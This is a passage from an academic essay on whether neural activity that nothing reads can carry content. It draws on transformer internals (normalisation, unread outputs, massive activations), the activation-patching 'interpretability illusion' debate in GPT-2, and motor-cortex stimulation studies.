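In models of this kind, every reader receives the stream through a LayerNorm. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* that one can therefore add the same constant to every coordinate after any block without changing what the model does, so the direction **1** is wholly unread. They prove that a model with d dimensions in its stream is equivalent to one with d − 1, and they used this redundancy to cut training and running time by 1 to 10 per cent.

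This seems to contradict the check by Makelov and colleagues, because GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. But their check concerned the weight matrices. Those matrices would respond to **1** if it reached them, so **1** is not in their null spaces, but LayerNorm removes it first. We can build the subtraction into each weight matrix W by replacing it with

W(I − **11**ᵀ/d),

where I is the identity matrix. Then **1** lies in the null space of every reader. For the question of what can affect the output, this is the right way to count, because no weight matrix ever receives the stream without the subtraction.

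Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm instead, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting their mean. It turns (1, 2, 6) into about (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) and (11, 12, 16) into about (0.83, 0.91, 1.21), so the readers receive different inputs in the two cases.

Under RMSNorm, it is hard for any direction to be wholly unread. Suppose every later weight matrix maps **v** to zero, and the rest of the stream is orthogonal to **v**. More activity along **v** still shrinks everything else, as with GPT-2's entropy neurons, because the norm rescales the whole stream according to its length. Changing the activity from c to −c leaves that length the same, so later computation depends on the activity's size but not its sign.

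In practice, models make little use of the direction **1**. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the residual stream and **1**. In six of them, the average angle was within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle, so the stream had almost no component along **1**. In GPT-2 XL, the average angle was 101.5 degrees, and the component was about a fifth of the stream vector's length. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether that component varies with the text.

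An engineer could make this direction informative by adding 5 to every coordinate whenever the text is in French. Anyone with access to the stream could then detect French perfectly, and the model would behave exactly as before. The added constant would carry the information that the text is French, according to the informational route to content, but under the strong thesis it would represent nothing, at least for the model.

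### Outputs that a model computes and never uses

When a language model processes a prompt, it normally computes every block at every position. But the next token depends only on the final state at the last position, as *UniPrefill* (2026) notes. Earlier positions matter only through their keys and values. The model stores these for every block, and each new token attends to them, as *TokenGate* (2026) describes.

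A block computes its keys and values from the vector that enters it, before its heads and MLP layer add anything, so other positions cannot read what the last block adds. Only the unembedding at the same position could read it, and at every prompt position except the last, the unembedding would predict a token that is already in the prompt. Nothing therefore reads the last block's output at those positions.

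The vector that enters the last block also has few readers at these positions. Only the key and value weights matter, because the query and MLP input weights affect only the output that the model discards. Many recent models compute fewer keys and values than queries to save memory. Suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions and the last block computes 1,024 numbers for the keys and 1,024 for the values. At least 2,048 dimensions are then null for both, and they can affect later tokens only through the normalisation.

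A program could skip the last block's unused output without changing the text the model generates. Skipping earlier blocks can change the text, because what they add affects the keys and values of later blocks. To skip them for most of a long prompt, Johnston and Smith (2026), in *RidgeFill*, estimated the vector entering each upper block and computed only what later tokens would read from it. With this method, a model with 64 blocks processed long prompts 1.25 to 1.31 times as fast. Its scores on a test of long texts fell by 1.2 and 1.4 points at two prompt lengths, too little to rule out chance.

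During training, the last block's outputs have a reader at every position, because the loss depends on the model's next-token prediction at each one. Suppose a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. At the word "in", the last block's output may still predict "Paris". If past readers can give a type of state its content, this output represents a wrong prediction. If content requires a current reader, it represents nothing unless someone requests the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens.

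### Massive activations and read-blindness

In many transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values far larger than the rest. These massive activations usually last through almost the whole network, although later blocks could subtract them. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues argue in *Which the Eye Fears*, a September 2026 preprint, that these activations last because later components barely read them. They trained four models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters and found five to ten massive coordinates in each.

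They measured read-blindness with an erasure score. For a given weight matrix and coordinate, it is

erasure = 1 / (1 + ρ),

where ρ is the total squared weight that the matrix gives to that coordinate, divided by the average for all coordinates. A coordinate that the matrix ignores completely scores 1, and one with average weight scores 0.5. The same formula applied to output weights measures how weakly a component can write to a coordinate.

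Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took each massive coordinate's highest score in any layer, then the median of those scores. The table gives the range of these medians across the four models, with the corresponding values of ρ.

| Weights | Erasure score | Squared weight relative to average (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.70 to 0.78 | 28 to 43% |
| Query | 0.63 to 0.66 | 52 to 59% |
| MLP input | 0.59 to 0.66 | 52 to 69% |
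| Key | 0.53 to 0.59 | 69 to 89% |
| Attention output | 0.49 to 0.51 | 96 to 104% |
| MLP output | 0.49 | 104% |

For the value, query and MLP input weights, almost every massive coordinate scored higher than almost every other coordinate. The output weights showed no such pattern, so components can write to these coordinates normally while reading them weakly.

But the model still reads massive coordinates, if weakly. Even in the value weights, they have more than a quarter of the average squared weight. Taking the square root, the response to a change of a given size is 53 to 65 per cent of the typical response. The changes can also be huge, since the largest value in the 1.28-billion-parameter model was about 2,270. Each score is the highest in any layer, so the weights in other layers may read these coordinates more strongly. For the four most extreme coordinates in that model, the value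 weights scored 0.86, which still leaves about a sixth of the average squared weight.

Other research suggests that later components do use massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once the first token's activation becomes massive, it influences attention in later layers and creates attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that heads copy almost the same value from these tokens whatever the text, which works like adding a constant to each head's output. When researchers gave a GPT-2 model an explicit constant to learn instead, the massive activations disappeared. The low scores for the key weights fit this role, because later tokens have to attend to the sink through its key but should copy little through its value. However, *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites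 evidence that suppressing massive activations does no harm in some models.

Massive activations are also poor candidates for unread content because they carry little information about the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that their sizes stay stable across inputs, and proposes that they arise when MLP layers in early blocks amplify certain inputs. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested this explanation, following the 1.28-billion-parameter model through 20,000 training steps. By step 2,300, read-blindness in the MLP layers already distinguished the coordinates that would become massive, while the strength of amplification did so only by step 4,500. They acknowledge that this order does not show that read-blindness causes the amplification. The result also comes from a single training run.

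They then trained three more versions of this model, each with one set of input weights forced to respond equally to all coordinates. That set was the value weights in two versions and the MLP input weights in the third. Massive activations appeared in all three, and the other input weights were still read-blind. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that read-blindness moves elsewhere when one pathway is forced to read all coordinates.

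The scores support this conclusion only in part. When the value weights were forced open, the score for the MLP input weights hardly changed, from 0.63 to 0.64, and the query score fell slightly, so read-blindness persisted in the other pathways but did not grow there. When the MLP input weights were forced open, the key score rose from 0.55 to 0.63, but the value score fell from 0.75 to 0.69. The largest activation also fell to 681. The model predicted text slightly better than the original did, so it evidently did not need read-blindness in its MLP layers to perform well.

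### How the readers differ in cortex and transformers

A recurrent circuit in cortex keeps reading its own state through the same connections. In the linear model used earlier, **x**′ = A**x** and **y** = C**x**, a direction **v** never affects the target only if

C**v** = 0, CA**v** = 0, CA²**v** = 0, and so on.

Each condition adds another null space in which **v** must lie, much as each later component does in a transformer. For the pendulum, the velocity direction is in the null space of C = (1, 0) and the position direction is in the null space of CA = (0, 1), but no direction is in both. So it is possible for a recurrent circuit with a single output to have no unread dimensions.

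*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel between a transformer's components, both across layers and across positions. Within one pass, only later blocks can read what a block adds, at the same position or later ones, and each of them has its own weights. Fewer blocks are therefore left to read the activity as it approaches the last block. A cortical circuit has no last block, so one has to follow its activity for as long as it lasts.

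Whether a direction goes unread is much easier to determine in a transformer than in motor cortex, because the transformer's list of readers is finite and every weight is known. For motor cortex, a researcher would need to know both A and the readout to every other brain area, as well as how learning changes them.

When a transformer generates text, its output returns to its input only as a token. The final state at the last position determines the probabilities from which the program picks the next token, and that token enters the first block at the next position. If two final states lead to the same token, the model does the same thing afterwards, however much the states differed. In motor cortex, by contrast, two states with the same immediate effect on the muscle can still lead to different movements.

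## How to tell activity that is read from activity that can only be decoded

If an experimenter can predict a monkey's reach from its preparatory activity, the activity carries information about the reach. The experimenter makes the prediction with a decoder, a new readout that is fitted to the recordings and exists only on the experimenter's computer. In the two-neuron example, a decoder with weights (1, −1) distinguishes left from right on every trial, even if the only thing that reads the neurons in the monkey is a muscle with weights (1, 1).

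Neuroscientists still often treat successful decoding as strong evidence of what a brain area represents. In 2019 Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein named this inference the decoder's dictum and argued against it, because a decoder can use information that the brain does not.

One response is to allow only linear decoders. Like a linear decoder, a neuron roughly adds up weighted inputs, so a neuron with the right connections could probably extract the same information. But successful linear decoding shows only that the information is in a usable format. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that such information may not count as a representation unless the area also passes it on to other parts of the system. It also suggests that a linear decoder could provide a standard of error, since even the best one will misclassify some states, and we might call those states misrepresentations.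 But if nothing in the brain reads the activity as the decoder does, the mistakes seem to be the decoder's.

Failed decoding is not conclusive either, because the experimenter may have recorded too few neurons, or the real reader may respond in a way that a linear decoder cannot copy.

### Information and use in language models

A probe is a decoder for a language model's internal activity. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for when a model's activity represents a property of its input. The activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows only that the activity meets the first criterion.

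*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies such criteria to a small network that compares two pairs of faces. The network should classify the pairs as alike if the expressions match in both pairs or in neither. Part of the network tracks whether the second pair matches, and the final answer depends on it. If that part registers a match when the expressions differ, the network gives the wrong answer, and it is natural to say that the part misrepresented the pair. This fits content-by-readout well, because the step that produces the answer succeeds only if the earlier part is right.

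*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria depend on the task. The same activity might represent a property when the model performs one task but not another, which makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, but the paper argues that neither explains anything alone. Without the possibility of error, though, the other two criteria require only that activity carry information that has an effect. Someone who thinks preparatory activity is a cause and not a representation can already accept that it meets both.

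Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a model's internal state is enough like a belief to count as one. They look for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. Their four conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. The use condition reflects the idea that beliefs guide action, so an internal state that lets a probe reliably detect truth is not a belief if it never affects the model's output.

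A probe trained to detect truth may detect something else. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier tests of probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when the sentences included negations. The probes had probably learned something that coincided with truth in the training sentences.

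There is also direct evidence that models do not use everything an experimenter can decode. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of GPT-2 XL in which some neurons' activity correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks that involved the concept.

### How a patch can create an effect

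To find out whether a model uses some activity, researchers can change the activity and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on one input, B, but replace some of its activity with activity from another input, A. They can also patch along a single direction **v** of length one:

**h**_B + (**v** · **h**_A − **v** · **h**_B)**v**,

where **h**_A and **h**_B are the activity for the two inputs. This gives B's activity the same component along **v** as A's and leaves everything at right angles to **v** unchanged.

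Suppose a layer has two coordinates and the output equals the second coordinate. Input A produces (1, 0) and input B produces (−1, 0), so the output is 0 for both. The first coordinate is causally disconnected from the output. The second is a dormant direction, which means it could affect the output but does not ordinarily vary between the inputs compared.

Now patch B from A along the diagonal, **v** = (1, 1)/√2. The component of A along **v** is 1/√2 and that of B is −1/√2, so the difference is √2. Adding √2 times **v** to B gives

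(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1),

and the output is 1, which neither input produces on its own. The two inputs differ along the diagonal only because of the first coordinate, but moving along the diagonal also changes the second. The patch therefore turns a difference that nothing reads into a change that the output does read. Copying either coordinate alone, or both together, would leave the output at 0.

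Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and give an example in which the patch appears to succeed completely. For an input x, their network has the hidden state (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. Only the third coordinate carries the input to the output. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The patched direction does not involve the third coordinate, but someone who saw only the output might conclude that the network carries its input along that direction.

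### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. A typical sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". To do this, the model keeps track of which name came first. The researchers patched activity from one sentence into another that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch should make the model output "John".

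They used an optimisation method to search for the single direction with the greatest effect in each of two places, the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP and the residual stream just after it. Earlier research had found that this MLP layer contributes little to the task. They then split each direction into a part that later weights read and a null part. For the MLP layer, these weights are its output matrix, and for the residual stream, they are the query weights of three heads that copy the answer.

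The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. At 100 per cent the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, null part | 0% | 0% |
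| MLP, all hidden activity | −8% | 0% |
| Stream, direction found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream, part that is read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Stream, null part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Stream, all activity | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect without its null part, even though the null part has no effect alone. Patching the layer's entire hidden activity made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its null part, and patching the whole stream had a similar effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the residual stream direction to track the order of the names, and that the MLP patch worked mainly by activating a dormant direction.

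Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence of what the layer learned in training.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu and colleagues argue that the test that removes a direction's null part can reject directions that a network uses. In the network with three coordinates, the third coordinate's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part the output reads is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify even the third coordinate as an illusion.

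But this result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length one, and when we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the discrepancy larger, but here rescaling removes it. The illusory direction also gives 5 when we rescale its read part, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both read parts lie along it. This small network therefore cannot show whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer's output matrix reads hundreds of dimensions.

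Wu and colleagues also think the effect in the MLP layer is too weak to matter, because the patch changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers. They point out that a patch can cut a model's preference for the correct name by about half without changing the answer, for example by lowering the name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. The effect in GPT-2 was larger than this example suggests. The model's average preference corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 per cent fall in that preference would reduce the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues consider this substantial for one component, since several components usually contribute to an answer.

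Another criticism is that the directions in a second experiment might work only for the facts they were fitted to. In that experiment, patches made a model complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome" instead of "Paris", and each direction was fitted to and tested on the same pair of facts. The criticism is fair, but it does not apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences used new names and wording.

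When Wu and colleagues repeated that experiment, patches in the residual stream changed about 70 per cent of answers, while patches in the MLP layer changed 4 per cent. They concluded that the MLP activity carries hardly any information about the order of the names. But Makelov and colleagues could clearly tell the two orders apart using activity in the layer's null space. The low score therefore shows that the model makes little use of this information, even though the layer contains it.

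The main disagreement is whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues say that activity naturally varies in null directions and that a direction the model uses need not be at right angles to them. In their view, the patching results show how the network distributes its representations. In the example with two coordinates, a and b, we could instead describe the state by s = a + b and d = a − b. The output is then (s − d)/2. Both s and d differ between A and B, and both affect the output, but their effects cancel. Patching along the diagonal changes s without changing d, which reveals the effect of s.

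We can't tell from the algebra alone which description is better. Makelov and colleagues think the MLP layer more likely plays no real part in the task. They doubt that exact cancellation is common, and they expect to find similar directions in MLP layers between almost any two components that communicate through the residual stream. That argument and the result with random weights are better reasons for suspicion than the size of the null part alone. On either description, though, the output does not depend on the difference between A and B until an experimenter intervenes.

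### Stimulating motor cortex

Stimulating the brain can also put neurons into states they would not normally enter. In their 2022 preprint *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues stimulated M1 and PMd while monkeys made delayed reaches. They used light in two monkeys, to activate excitatory neurons they had made light-sensitive, and electrical pulses in two others.

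The light moved the population's state farther than the greatest distance between any two states during normal reaching. This displacement overlapped more than expected by chance with the dimensions in which activity varies most during reaches. Yet the hand's path did not change, and the displacement faded quickly when the light went off. The only effect on behaviour was a modest delay in starting the reach when the light was delivered to PMd at the go signal.

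The light shifted the neural states for all reaches in the same way, which preserved the differences between them. Electrical pulses caused a similar shift, but in some sessions they also drew the states for different reaches towards a common point. In some sessions, mostly with stimulation in M1, the hand visibly changed course. Across the M1 sessions, the hand's velocity changed more when the states converged more (R² = 0.63). The size of the overall shift did not predict the effect on the hand. In PMd, the relation between convergence and movement was weaker and not statistically significant.

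O'Shea and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two sets of dimensions: those in which activity varies most, and those that affect what the circuit does next. In their model of 1,500 to 2,500 excitatory and inhibitory units, the reach is sustained by a number of dimensions equal to 1 per cent of the number of units. A random push of length one has a component of about √0.01 = 0.1 in those dimensions, so even a strong random push can have little lasting effect.

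The model also helps with a problem that patching raises, that an effect may come from a normally dormant pathway. O'Shea and colleagues fitted the model only to trials without stimulation, but in most datasets its predictions correlated strongly with how neural activity recovered after electrical stimulation. This suggests that the circuit followed its normal dynamics even in states far from those of an ordinary reach.

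The experiment shows that large variation in a dimension is weak evidence that anything reads it, even when that variation accompanies a movement. It doesn't test whether preparatory dimensions are null for the muscles, because neither kind of stimulation targeted particular dimensions and the researchers inferred from a model which dimensions matter.

### What each kind of evidence shows about a reader

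The example with two coordinates shows how different methods can seem to disagree about the same system.

| Method | Result in the example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The first coordinate separates A from B perfectly | The activity carries information | Whether the system uses it |
| Inspecting weights | The output gives the first coordinate a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1 | Which changes a reader could respond to | Whether those changes normally occur |
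| Ablation | Setting either coordinate to zero changes nothing | Whether the system depends on the activity | What the activity contributes |
| Patching | The whole state has no effect, but the diagonal does | Whether a particular difference can change the output | Whether it does so in normal operation |

A good decoder would nearly settle whether activity has content if carrying information were enough, but if content depends on the activity being read, decoding only identifies activity worth testing.

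Inspecting the weights can provide the strongest evidence that nothing reads the activity and so, on the strong thesis, that the activity represents nothing. A nonzero weight is much weaker evidence that activity is read, because the direction it reads from may be dormant.

Ablation removes activity or replaces it with a constant. It can show that a system needs some activity without showing that the system needs any information in it, as with deCharms and Zador's steadily firing neuron. Ablation can also fail to reveal that activity is read, because backup components in a language model sometimes take over when researchers remove another component.

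Patching with matched controls is the best test of content-by-readout, because it can change one difference between two inputs and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers should also patch the null part, the read part and the whole component separately, and check whether the patched state resembles states that real inputs produce. In the example, the patched state (0, 1) resembles neither input's state. The matched shuffling in the dark-space experiments is another kind of control.

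Even a well-controlled patch cannot rule out that the activity is a cause and not a representation. Copying one pendulum's starting height to another would also change the second pendulum's swing, though the height represents nothing. To show that the activity is a representation, an experiment would also need to show that it can be wrong and that its errors help explain the system's mistakes, as in the network that compares faces.

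None of these methods, applied to a finished system, can show what its activity was selected or trained to do. This history matters for the producer route and for versions of content-by-readout in which past readers can give activity its content. Researchers could investigate it in a language model by running the same tests on copies saved during training.
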